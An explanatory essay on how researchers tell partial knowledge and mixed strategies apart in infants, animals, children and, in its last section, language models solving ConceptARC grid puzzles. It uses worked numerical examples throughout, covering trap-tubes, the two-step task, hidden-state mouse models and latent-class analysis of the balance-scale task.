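Infants can seem to have a piece of knowledge in one test and lack it in another. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that infants younger than about eight months do not search for a toy after someone covers it, and concluded that they do not yet understand that hidden objects still exist. But much younger infants look longer when a screen seems to pass through a hidden box than when the box stops the screen, which suggests that they know the box is there.

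One explanation is that the younger infants know where the toy is but cannot plan the steps needed to uncover it. Yuko Munakata, James McClelland, Mark Johnson and Robert Siegler tested this in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997). They taught seven-month-olds to get a distant toy by, for example, pulling the towel it was resting on. They then put a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the toy. The infants had to do the same thing in both cases but were better at getting the toy when they could see it. Difficulty with planning therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

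Munakata and her colleagues proposed that an infant's representation of a hidden object starts weak and gets stronger with experience. A weak representation might be enough for the infant to notice that something odd has happened, but not enough to guide a reach. They built a neural network that learned to predict when an object would reappear from behind a moving screen, and its internal signal for the hidden object grew stronger as it learned. The network could use this signal to predict before it could use it to reach. But they designed the part that controlled reaching to develop later, so the simulation shows only that a graded representation could produce the gap between noticing and reaching seen in infants.

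In *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition?* (1998), the psychologist Marshall Haith similarly objected that researchers moved too quickly from differences in looking time to claims that infants have a concept, as though the concept must be either present or absent. He thought simpler perceptual explanations were often available. For example, an infant might look longer because what it sees does not match a lingering sensory trace of what it just saw.

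A weak representation and a lingering sensory trace may be hard to tell apart when the object has been hidden only briefly. Longer delays would help, because a sensory trace should fade quickly at any age, while a representation that strengthens with experience should let older infants cope with longer delays. The infant's knowledge would then vary in strength, whereas the pigeon's might vary in the range of pictures it covers.

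### Causal knowledge in the trap-tube

The rooks' knowledge in the trap-tube experiment also seemed to generalise only part of the way. Seven rooks solved the first two tubes, but only one, Guillem, solved the two harder ones. No single visual cue would solve both, as Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) explain in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*. Each of these harder tubes had a black disc the food could slide across on one side and a gap it could fall through on the other. In one tube, bungs blocked both ends, so the bird had to move the food away from the disc and let it fall through the gap. The other tube rested on a shelf, where fallen food was out of reach, so the bird had to slide the food across the disc.

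The other six birds performed at chance on both tubes, but each tube had only 20 trials. A bird needed at least 15 correct choices to score significantly above chance, and a bird that chose correctly 70 per cent of the time would reach 15 only about two times in five. Some of the six may therefore have had partial knowledge that the test was too short to detect.

An experiment with chimpanzees provides better evidence of partial knowledge. Seed and colleagues describe eight chimpanzees that learned a similar task with a trap in a box, one of which passed both harder versions. The researchers then gave these chimpanzees a new apparatus that differed in size, shape, colour and material. The experienced animals solved it quickly, while all but one of a group of inexperienced chimpanzees failed to solve it in 150 trials. Most of the experienced chimpanzees had therefore learned something that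 helped them with the new apparatus, even though they had failed the harder versions of the old one. Some of their advantage may have come from general practice with puzzles, which a comparison group trained on an unrelated puzzle could have ruled out.

Seed and colleagues propose that animals can have a kind of knowledge between perceptual cues and full causal understanding. They distinguish three kinds:

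- Perceptual knowledge links the look of the task to a response, such as "move the food away from the side with the horizontal line".
- Structural knowledge represents the properties that make the trap work, such as the solidity of a barrier.
- Symbolic knowledge lets one thing stand for another, so that a blue line on a cover can represent a barrier underneath it.

Two changes to the task could distinguish perceptual from structural knowledge. If the barrier is made of something too flimsy to stop the food, an animal with only perceptual knowledge should still avoid the horizontal line, while the change should disrupt the performance of an animal with structural knowledge. If the task has to be done by touch in the dark, an animal with only perceptual knowledge should fail, while one with structural knowledge should still be able to find a solid barrier.

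In one test of the proposal, apes could pull either of two strings tied to food, one intact and the other with a gap in the middle. Five of six chimpanzees and three of six bonobos learned to pull the intact string. The researchers also covered the middle of the strings and stuck an intact and a broken string on top of the cover, directly above the real ones. The gap looked much the same and predicted the food just as well, but none of the apes solved this version in 100 trials. If they had only learned to avoid the side with a gap, they should have solved both versions.

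Children showed a similar pattern with the trap box. All eight children aged three and a half solved a transparent version, but none of that age, and only half of those aged six and a half, solved a covered version with stickers marking the traps and barriers. Seed and colleagues suggest that the covered version requires symbolic knowledge, which develops much later.

Seed and colleagues describe two experiments that count against a simple version of the sceptical view that animals are just predisposed to notice cues that usually matter in nature. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli have defended an account of this kind. In the first experiment, chimpanzees had to find the one bottle of juice among five. They quickly learned to choose it when it was heavier than the others, but not when it was a different colour. In the second, neither weight nor colour was causally connected to the reward, and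 apes learned about weight no faster than about colour. A general tendency to notice weight would have helped in both experiments.

### Three dimensions of causal cognition

Starzak and Gray (2021), in *Towards ending the animal cognition war*, agree that something between simple association and full human understanding needs explaining, but they are not convinced that a third, structural category explains it. Penn and Povinelli's account already allows for associations that favour useful cues, and it could be developed in more detail. The structural category also doesn't specify which species represent which properties, or how well. Starzak and Gray propose instead describing an animal's causal cognition along three dimensions.

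An animal might learn about causes from the effects of its own actions, from watching others act, or from events in which nobody acts, such as the wind shaking fruit from a tree. New Caledonian crows learn well from their own actions, and can infer an object's weight from how it moves in a breeze, but they show no ability to imitate other crows.

The second is integration, the extent to which an animal can combine different pieces of causal information. It might know that pushing one thing moves another, and also that the two have to touch, but be unable to put these facts together. It might also fail to act on what it has learned by watching. Starzak and Gray cite an experiment in which two-year-olds learned that one event predicted another but did not produce the first event themselves to bring about the second.

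The third is explicitness, which they measure by how flexibly an animal can use what it knows. The piping plover, a small shorebird, combines a lot of information to decide whether another animal is a predator. But once it has decided, its only response is to pretend to have a broken wing, so its integration is fairly high but its explicitness is low.

Guillem's success with the trap-tubes is mainly evidence about the third dimension, because solving both of the harder tubes suggests more flexible use of causal information than the other six rooks showed. On the first dimension, the experiment shows only that the rooks could learn from their own actions, because it did not test the other sources. It also provides little evidence about integration. Guillem's place in the model is therefore mostly unknown, even though the bird passed every test.

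Starzak and Gray want to give each dimension a value from 0 to 1, so that researchers can measure how far apart species are. They say they do not yet know how to turn behaviour into such values, but suggest starting with standardised test scores. They also propose averaging the several parts of each dimension. If we gave the New Caledonian crow 1 for learning from its own actions, 1 for learning from natural events and 0 for learning from others, its value for sources would be about 0.67. A species that could learn from its own actions and from others, but not from natural events, would get the same value, so researchers would still need the separate scores to tell the two apart.

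## Subjects that use more than one strategy

A group's average score can be just as ambiguous. It could come from people who each use a single strategy, or from people with mixed competence, who switch between strategies or combine them in one answer.

### Children's addition

For about 15 years, psychologists widely accepted that children in the first two years of school add small numbers by starting at the larger number and counting up by the smaller one. Given 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". This is called the min strategy, because the smaller number (the minimum) sets how many counts the child needs. If children add this way, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, notes that this prediction had held for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and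 special education.

In a 1987 study, Siegler timed children's answers and asked them how they had worked each one out. When he averaged the times over all trials, he found the same straight line as earlier researchers. But the children reported using the min strategy on only 36 per cent of trials. They described five strategies, and most children used at least three. Apart from the min strategy, the most common were counting up from one and recalling the answer.

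A simplified example shows how the min strategy could predict the averages so well even though children mostly used other strategies. Suppose each count takes one second, recall takes one second, and children use the three common strategies equally often. The table shows the time in seconds for four problems.

| Problem | Min strategy | Counting from one | Recall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
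| 6 + 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 6 + 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3.67 |
| 6 + 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 6 + 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 5.00 |

The averages lie on a straight line, although only a third of the answers came from the min strategy. The line is less steep than it would be if every child used that strategy, but a researcher who didn't already know how fast children count would have no reason to notice this.

Children's reports of their own thinking could be wrong, so Siegler checked the reports against their solution times. On trials where children said they had used the min strategy, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86 per cent of the variance in solution times, more than in the data as a whole. On trials where they reported any other strategy, it always accounted for less than 40 per cent. Sorting the trials by made-up reports should not have produced this difference.

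Children's reports of their own strategies are sometimes wrong. In a later study, Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds who did not yet know the min strategy seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered it. Some of them said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. The researchers could correct these reports because they had filmed the children.

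Children also choose their strategies sensibly. They use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5. Young children find it harder to start counting in the middle of the sequence, and doing so saves nine of the ten counts on 9 + 1 but only five on 5 + 5. In the study with Jenkins, problems such as 24 + 3, which are very tedious to count from one, raised the use of the min strategy from 15 to 65 per cent of counting trials within two sessions. The children kept using it when easier problems returned.

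Siegler built a computer simulation that makes similar choices without a process to supervise them. Each strategy has a strength, which depends on how fast and accurate it has been on the current problem and on problems in general. The simulation picks a strategy with a probability proportional to its strength. If it picks recall, it draws an answer in the same way from those linked to the problem. For example, if "3" has 80 per cent of the total strength of the answers linked to 2 + 1, the simulation draws "3" 80 per cent of the time. If the strength of the answer's link is below a confidence threshold, the simulation picks a strategy again.

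A lean explanation fits the answers a child recalls through learned links, and a richer one fits those the child works out by counting, a procedure that works for new numbers. In the simulation, associative learning also determines whether it recalls or counts. Each time the simulation counts its way to the right answer, it strengthens the link between the problem and that answer, until it can recall the answer without counting.

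Averaging over people can hide differences between them, just as averaging over trials hid differences between trials in Siegler's study. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* concerns two standard models of how people judge similarity and identify stimuli. Both models often fit the averaged data excellently, even when they fit no individual's data.

### The opposites rule

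In Siegler's study, the children could describe what they were doing. Rats and pigeons cannot, so researchers need a task in which the answers themselves show which strategy produced them. David Shanks and Richard Darby introduced one in *Feature-Based and Rule-Based Generalization in Human Associative Learning* (1998). Participants learn which cues predict an outcome. With letters for the cues, two of the problems are:

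- A alone and B alone each bring the outcome, but A and B together do not.
- C alone and D alone each bring nothing, but C and D together bring the outcome.

Both problems follow one rule, that a pair has the opposite effect to its members. Researchers also train participants on some problems with a part missing, then test them on that part. The table lists four such problems, from a version given to pigeons and people in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (Maes, De Filippo and colleagues, 2015). A learner that goes by surface features expects a pair and its members to have the same effect.

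| Training | Untrained case | Prediction of the opposites rule | Prediction of surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F each bring nothing | E and F together | Outcome | Nothing |
| K and L each bring the outcome | K and L together | Nothing | Outcome |
| G and H together bring the outcome | G or H alone | Nothing | Outcome |
| I and J together bring nothing | I or J alone | Outcome | Nothing |

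An animal can learn the complete problems without the rule by treating "A and B together" as an extra cue with its own link to the outcome. In the Rescorla-Wagner equation, A and B might each have a strength of 1 and their combination a strength of −2, so the total when they appear together is 0. But this doesn't help with a new pair, K and L. Their combination has no strength yet, so the animal should expect the outcome even more strongly when they appear together than when either appears alone.

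Training needs to include both kinds of complete problem. An animal trained only on A, B and their combination might respond less to any new pair just because it resembles the old pair, which brought no outcome, and this would look like the opposites rule. When C and D together do bring the outcome, the fact that two cues appear together no longer predicts whether the outcome will follow.

For these reasons, researchers on both sides of the debate mostly accept the task as a test of rules. *The neural correlates of similarity- and rule-based generalization* describes success on it as beyond any simple associative account. Maes and colleagues mention one partial exception, an associative model by Verguts and Fias that can produce the rule's answers for new pairs but not for single cues that the learner has met only in pairs.

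Shanks and Darby found that people who had learned the training problems very accurately tended to answer the untrained cases by the rule, while those who had learned them less well relied on surface features. Averaging everyone's answers would have suggested a weak tendency toward one strategy or the other, which might describe hardly anyone.

Maes and colleagues then ran two experiments, one with rats and one with pigeons, and a closely matched version of each with people. The rats pressed a lever for water when they heard certain sounds or saw certain changes in the lights. The pigeons saw Chinese characters, alone or in pairs, and had to peck on the left or the right.

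| Subjects | Number classed as following the rule |
|---|---|
| Rats | 0 of 24 |
| People on the rats' task | 26 of 48 |
| Pigeons | 0 of 6 |
| People on the pigeons' task | 16 of 25 |

The pigeons followed the rule on only 6 to 38 per cent of trials with the new displays. They would have followed it about half the time by guessing, so they were systematically going by surface features. They also did worse than chance when they first met the second complete problem, as though they had learned something like "peck right when there is more on the screen". People learned the second problem faster than the first, which suggests that many had already found a rule.

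These results leave open whether rats and pigeons can learn any rule of this kind. Each animal saw only one complete problem of each type, and pigeons needed hundreds of pictures before they fully transferred "same" and "different". The opposites rule is also hard for people. Only about half of the adults who master the training problems apply it, and Maes and colleagues cite work by Andy Wills and others in which people who had mastered the problems relied on surface features when they had to attend to something else as well. Strategy may therefore vary with how much attention a person can spare, as well as from person to person.

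The table may not show two distinct kinds of people. In the pigeons' task, Maes and colleagues classed anyone who agreed with the rule on more than half of the new trials as following it. Each person had about 24 such trials, and 12 of the 25 people agreed with the rule on 9 to 15 of them. Someone who guessed on every trial would score in that range about 85 per cent of the time. Some of these people may have been guessing, and others may have switched between the rule and surface features or been influenced by both. People also seem to have received feedback during this test, so someone who started by using surface features could have learned some of the answers. The clearest cases are the people with extreme scores, such as the person who got every familiar trial right and followed the rule on 88 per cent of the new ones. Latent-class models, which estimate groups from whole patterns of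 answers, avoid a fixed cut-off such as one half.

### Planning and habit in the same choice

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that could show two strategies contributing to one answer, which neither of the experiments above was designed to do. Seventeen people each made about 200 rounds of choices. In each round, the person first chose between two symbols, here called A and B. A usually led to one screen, say a green one, and B to a blue one, but on 30 per cent of rounds each led to the other's screen. The person then chose between two more symbols on that screen, and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

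The researchers looked at whether a person repeated their first choice on the next round. A habitual strategy, which reinforcement-learning researchers call model-free, repeats choices that have been rewarded. A planning strategy, which they call model-based, uses knowledge of where each symbol usually leads. The two strategies produce different choices after a symbol leads to a screen it rarely leads to. Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen and wins. A person relying on habit would tend to choose A again because it was followed by a win, while a planner would tend to choose B because it usually leads to the blue screen.

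| Last round | Effect of habit | Effect of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

On average, people showed both effects. They repeated choices more often after a win, as habit predicts, but this tendency was weaker when the win followed a rare transition, as planning predicts.

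Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which each person works out both values for each option and adds them together:

value = w × (planned value) + (1 − w) × (habitual value)

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for someone who acts only from habit. Suppose the best symbol on the green screen wins 30 per cent of the time and the best on the blue screen wins 70 per cent. The planned value of A is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, and that of B is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. But A has recently had some lucky rounds, so its habitual value is 0.58 and B's is 0.42. If w is 0.6, the combined values are:

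- A: 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.484
- B: 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.516

The person will lean slightly towards B. In the experiment, the median person weighted planning at 39 per cent and habit at 61 per cent. Someone with those weights would lean slightly towards A, with 0.518 for A and 0.482 for B.

People differed, but some showed the effects of both habit and planning, so the group's average did not come only from mixing people who planned with people who acted from habit. When the researchers estimated the effects for each of the 17 people, seven showed both, seven showed only habit and three showed only planning. Each person played 200 rounds, so those who showed one effect could easily have had a second that was too weak to detect. The researchers also compared whole models, and estimated that the combined model best described about 48 per cent of the population, followed by a purely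 habitual model at 18 per cent.

Someone who shows both effects and has a weight of 0.6 might combine both values in every choice, or might plan on 60 per cent of rounds and act from habit on the rest. We could tell these two possibilities apart if people always chose the option with the higher value. With the values above, someone who combined them would choose B every time, while someone who switched would choose B 60 per cent of the time. But real choices are noisy, so someone who combines them also chooses A fairly often when the values are this close. Daw and colleagues assumed that each person's weight stayed the same throughout, so their model could not detect switching.

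Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, rises when a reward is better than expected. Many researchers thought this signal came from a purely habitual system. Daw and colleagues found that it also reflected planned values, and more so in people whose choices showed more planning. This fits a process that combines habitual and planned values before the person acts. However, the analysis pooled many rounds, so a signal that reflected habitual values in some rounds and planned values in others could also have looked like a blend. Researchers can look for combined mechanisms more directly in language models, by changing one part of the network and observing the answer.

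### Mice that switch between states

Researchers can detect switching if each strategy lasts for a while, because answers from the same strategy then come in runs. Zoe Ashwood and colleagues used this pattern in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (2022). In one of the tasks they analysed, a mouse sees a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turns a wheel to report the side. The patch is sometimes faint and sometimes obvious. Trained mice make occasional mistakes even when it is obvious, and researchers had usually treated these mistakes as lapses with the same small probability on every trial.

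Ashwood and colleagues instead supposed that a mouse is always in one of several hidden states, each with a different rule for turning what the mouse sees into a choice. The rule has a weight for the patch, a weight for a general preference for one side, and weights for what happened on the previous trial. After each trial, the mouse either stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on that current state. The researchers never observe the states. They find the weights and probabilities that together make the mouse's actual sequence of choices most likely, then calculate how likely the mouse was to be in each state on each trial.

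The states were similar across mice. In one, which the researchers called "engaged", choices depended heavily on the patch. In the others, the mice mostly favoured one side and made many more errors. A state typically lasted tens to hundreds of trials, and mice often changed state several times in a session.

The order of a subject's errors can help distinguish independent lapses from a temporary change of strategy. Suppose a mouse misses 20 per cent of the obvious patches on the right. If these are independent lapses, then after one miss it should still miss the next obvious patch on the right 20 per cent of the time. But suppose instead that the mouse is always correct when engaged and spends a fifth of its time in a state where it only turns left. If it has a 98 per cent chance of staying in that state after each trial, the state lasts 50 trials on average, and after one miss on the right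 the mouse is about 96 per cent likely to miss the next patch there too. Both cases produce the same overall score and the same graph of accuracy against the visibility of the patch.

If the mouse's errors are independent lapses, it has one ability that it exercises imperfectly. If they come in runs, the mouse may see the patch and use it very well for long periods, then hardly use it at all. A researcher studying how mice see would do better to analyse the engaged periods separately.

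A model with three states will always divide the trials among three states, even if a mouse's attention rises and falls by degrees. Showing that several states predict choices better than one does not show that the boundaries between them are sharp. The method is much less useful if a subject switches strategy on almost every trial, as the children did with their sums, because there are no long runs to find. In that case researchers need to know which problems favour which strategy, or have other evidence of what the subject did on each trial.

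### When a mixture is an artefact

The two-step task that Daw and colleagues designed became very popular because it seems to measure planning and habit separately. But a subject that uses only one strategy can produce the pattern that researchers take as evidence of both, or even the pattern expected of a pure planner.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several strategies on a version of the task that would suit animals better. Each first choice led to its usual place 80 per cent of the time, and there was no second choice. One place gave a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these rates swapped from time to time. They changed the task because planning brings almost no advantage in the original, where a simulated planner won on 55.7 per cent of rounds, a simulated habit-based agent on 55.8 per cent, and random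 choice on 50 per cent. In the new version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent and the habit-based agent on 59.4 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found, by simulation, that planning brought no advantage in the original task. A low weight on planning in the original task may therefore mean that a person saw no reason to plan.

In the new version, a simulated subject using a purely habitual strategy unexpectedly seemed to plan. Its tendency to repeat a choice depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare, even though it had no information about the transitions.

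The subject's preference before the round began explains this. Call a choice correct if it usually leads to the place that is paying well. After a correct choice, the chance of a rare transition followed by a win is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. After an incorrect choice, it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. So rounds with a rare transition and a win are mostly rounds where the subject chose incorrectly. Subjects tend to choose incorrectly when they have no strong preference, which also makes them less likely to repeat their choice. They therefore switch more after these rounds, even though they learned nothing from the transition. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can correct for this by including in the analysis whether each choice was correct.

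Their next two strategies are harder to catch. The simplest version of one needs only four instructions:

- After a win in the green place, choose A.
- After no win in the green place, choose B.
- After a win in the blue place, choose B.
- After no win in the blue place, choose A.

Someone who chose A, went to the blue place by a rare transition and won would now choose B, as a planner would. These instructions produce the planner's entry in every row of the earlier table. But a subject can learn them by reward alone, as four separate habits, without knowing where A or B leads. Akam and colleagues found that a simulated subject that learned this way passed as a planner, even with the corrected analysis.

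The other strategy is more sophisticated. The subject uses its recent wins and losses to infer which place is probably the better source of rewards at the moment, and it has a fixed habit for each possibility, choosing A when the better place is green and B when it is blue. Inferring something it cannot see goes beyond a simple habit, but the subject doesn't use a prediction of where its choice will lead. This strategy is hard to classify as rich or lean, and the choices it produces look very much like a planner's.

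Both strategies won more often than simple habit in the new version, so a heavily trained animal would have a reason to learn them. They are less of a concern when the subjects are people who have been told how the task works, because Akam and colleagues think there is strong evidence that such people plan. But even these people could come to use them after long practice.

Changing the task can block these shortcuts. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the usual and rare transitions occasionally swap, so that A now usually leads to the blue place. A subject that has learned "after a win in the green place, choose A" will then choose wrongly until it relearns its habits, whereas a planner only has to update its knowledge of where each choice leads.

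A person who only plans can also be mistaken for one who mixes planning with habit, if they plan with a wrong model of the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed this in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). One of their simulated planners learned more from what happened after common transitions than after rare ones. A person might do this if they thought the rare transitions were flukes that were little help in predicting what would happen later.

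Suppose, for example, that a planner expects to win half the time on either screen, chooses A, and then updates the value of the screen it reaches. It moves that value 40 per cent of the way towards the result (1 for a win, 0 for no win) after a usual transition, but only 20 per cent of the way after a rare one. After a usual transition to the green screen and a win, green's value rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Since A leads to green 70 per cent of the time and B only 30 per cent, A's planned value is then higher than B's by (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.08. The table gives this advantage for each kind of round and shows how an analyst could divide it between planning and habit.

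| Last round | Advantage of repeating A | Apparent planning | Apparent habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Usual screen, no win | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Rare screen, win | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Rare screen, no win | +0.04 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

A mixture of habit and planning can fit a mistaken planner's choices perfectly, even though the planner uses no habit. More data from this planner would only make the analyst more confident in the mixture. This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the data could, even in principle, tell one explanation from another. Longer sequences of choices might distinguish the two explanations, but only if the researcher includes the mistaken planner among the models to compare.

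Feher da Silva and Hare also tested people, giving them much more detailed instructions with a story that explained why the rare transitions happened. In one version, the symbols stood for magic carpets that flew to different mountains, and the wind sometimes blew a carpet off course. With these instructions, people mostly chose as planners would and showed little or no sign of simple habit. The researchers also found evidence that many people given the usual instructions misunderstood the task in important ways.

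If a separate habitual system contributed around 60 per cent of the value of each choice, it is hard to see why a better story would nearly remove that contribution. People who understand a task may rely more on planning, so the instructions may have reduced their use of habit rather than shown that they never used it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people never combine planning with habit. But the 61 per cent that Daw and colleagues estimated measures habit only if the people in their study planned with the right model, and at least some of them probably did not. Siegler's children are a more secure case of mixed competence, because their reports, their solution times and sometimes their audible counting all pointed to the same strategy on the same trial.

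## What success on individual items reveals

Siegler could check how children added by timing and questioning them. Researchers who have only the answers can still tell strategies apart if they choose items so that each strategy leads to correct answers on a different set.

### The balance-scale task

In the balance-scale task, a child sees a beam resting on a central support. Evenly spaced pegs stick up along each arm, and some hold blocks of equal weight. The child has to predict whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level. To be right every time, the child has to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the two products.

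In 1976, Siegler proposed that children progress through a series of four rules on this task, and he sorted the items into types that would show which rule a child was using. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, describe his rules and a fifth, addition, that later researchers proposed:

- Weight only: the side with more blocks goes down.
- Weight first: the side with more blocks goes down, and distance matters only if the numbers are equal.
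- Guess on conflict: both weight and distance matter, but the child guesses if one favours the left and the other the right.
- Addition: if weight and distance conflict, the child adds the number of blocks to the distance on each side and compares the sums.
- Multiplication: the child compares the products.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers each rule would give on each of six items. "3 on peg 2" means three blocks on the second peg from the centre.

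| Left | Right | Side that falls | Weight only | Weight first | Guess on conflict | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 2 | Left | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 on peg 1 | 2 on peg 3 | Right | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 3 | Left | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 on peg 1 | 2 on peg 3 | Right | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
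| 3 on peg 2 | 1 on peg 5 | Left | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 on peg 3 | 5 on peg 1 | Left | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | | | 50 | 67 | 56 | 67 | 100 |

A child who puts weight first and a child who adds would both average 67 per cent, but the fourth and fifth items separate them. The average can also fall when a child learns something. A child who has just realised that distance always matters, but doesn't yet know how to combine it with weight, drops from 67 to 56 per cent.

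The test needs several items of each type, because a child who guesses among three answers will get any one item right a third of the time. The chance of guessing five in a row correctly is about 1 in 243.

### Latent-class models

Siegler compared each child's answers with those each rule would give, and assigned the child to the rule that matched best. The number of mismatches he allowed was arbitrary, and the method could not find a rule he had not already thought of.

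Latent-class analysis avoids both problems. It is a mixture model, a statistical model in which each response comes from one of several processes with estimated shares. Here the processes are classes of children, and the researcher estimates from the answers how large each class is and how its members respond. The model gives the probability of a whole set of answers as

P(r₁, r₂, …, r_I) = Σ_c π_c × Π_i P(r_i | c)

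In this formula:

- I is the number of items, and r_i is the child's answer to item i (left, right or level).
- c is a class of children, and π_c is the share of all children who belong to it.
- P(r_i | c) is the probability that a child in class c gives the answer r_i to item i.
- Π_i multiplies these probabilities over all the items, and Σ_c adds up the results over all the classes.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that once we know a child's class, the answer to one item doesn't help us predict the answer to another.

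Suppose children fall into two classes of equal size, one using only weight and the other using addition. Each child gives their rule's answer 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two answers 5 per cent of the time. One child gets the second, fourth and fifth items in the table right. The probability of these answers is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.00225, in the weight-only class and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.0405, in the addition class. The child is therefore about 95 per cent likely to be using addition.

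But the child got all three items right, as a child who multiplies usually would. If we add a third class of the same size for multiplication, a child in that class has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, of giving these answers, and this child is about 94 per cent likely to be multiplying. A model can assign a high probability to the wrong strategy if it leaves out the one the child used. Researchers therefore compare how well models with different numbers of classes account for everyone's answers.

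Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, applied the method to 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found classes that corresponded to rules, though some differed from Siegler's. These pupils had not learned the correct rule, and the rules of pupils in transition between stages were hard to identify.

Jansen and van der Maas also analysed simulated answers from McClelland's neural network, which McClelland and Jenkins had argued in 1991 acquires rules in sudden steps. Latent-class models did not fit the network's answers, and they concluded that rules could not describe its behaviour. The network's overall progress could therefore resemble a child's even though its answers to individual items did not fall into a few fixed patterns.

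### Distinct rules or a weighted sum

Some psychologists doubt that children use distinct rules on this task at all. They think a child combines weight and distance into a single impression, and that children differ mainly in how much weight they give to each. Hofman and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical model. For each item, the child works out

θ = α × Δw + (1 − α) × Δd

Here Δw is how many more blocks there are on the right than on the left, Δd is how much further out the blocks on the right are, α is the importance the child gives to the number of blocks, and C is the child's threshold. The child predicts that the right side will fall if θ is above C, that the left side will fall if θ is below −C, and that the beam will stay level otherwise.

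Unlike a rule, the weighted sum predicts different answers to items of the same type. Take a child with an α of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5. If two blocks are on the first peg on the left and two are on the second peg on the right, θ is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the child wrongly predicts that the beam will stay level. If the blocks on the right are on the fourth peg instead, θ is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and the child correctly predicts that the right side will go down. A child using the weight-only rule would get both items wrong, and a child using the weight-first rule would get both right. If a test used only one of these distances, a researcher could easily mistake the child's graded ability for one of the two rules.

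Hofman and colleagues fitted a model with distinct rules, a model with the weighted sum, and a hybrid to two sets of data. The hybrid has distinct classes, but also lets the difference between the products on the two sides affect how hard an item is. The rule model fitted best for 779 children who took a paper test, while the hybrid fitted best for 808 children who played an online version.

The online game had a 20-second time limit, immediate feedback and rewards for fast correct answers, and its players were younger on average. Any of these differences could have made the children's answers more graded, and the comparison doesn't show which one did. It does suggest that whether children seem to use distinct rules depends partly on how researchers test them.

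### Ten queries on one puzzle

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a large set of grid puzzles that allows a similar analysis of AI models. Each puzzle, or task, starts with three examples, each a pair of grids made of coloured cells. In every pair, the same hidden rule has turned the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, called a test query. For instance, each grid might contain a hollow yellow rectangle and some red cells, and the rule might be to turn the red cells inside the rectangle green. An answer counts only if every cell is correct, so a solver is very unlikely to succeed by guessing.

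ConceptARC-100 has 100 tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", and ten query grids for each task. The solver could therefore have the right rule for a task, no rule, or a rule that works on only some of the ten grids.

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. All eight have public weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48 per cent of the queries. It solved at least one query in 93.21 per cent of the tasks, and all ten queries in 23.17 per cent.

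These three figures rule out two simple explanations. The predictions below are not in the paper, but they follow from its figures.

If the model had the same 63.48 per cent chance of solving every query, it would solve all ten of a task's queries about 1.1 per cent of the time (0.6348¹⁰), and at least one in almost every task. If it had instead mastered some tasks and had no grasp of the rest, it would solve all ten queries in about 63.5 per cent of tasks and none in the others.

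A third possibility is that each task has its own success rate, and that these rates vary smoothly between 0 and 1. The beta distribution is a convenient curve for this. It has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a / (a + b). The probability of solving all ten queries is

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + 9)/(a + b + 9)

When a is 0.95 and b is 0.55, the first term, the chance of solving the first query, is 0.63. The second term, the chance of solving another query after one success, is 0.78. It is higher because a task is more likely to be one of the easier ones if the first query was solved. The tenth term, the chance of solving another query after nine successes, is 0.95.

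| | At least one query solved | All ten solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.21% | 23.17% |
| Same chance on every query | about 100% | 1.1% |
| Full mastery or none | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Smoothly varying rates | 94% | 23% |
| Two classes of task | 93% | 23% |

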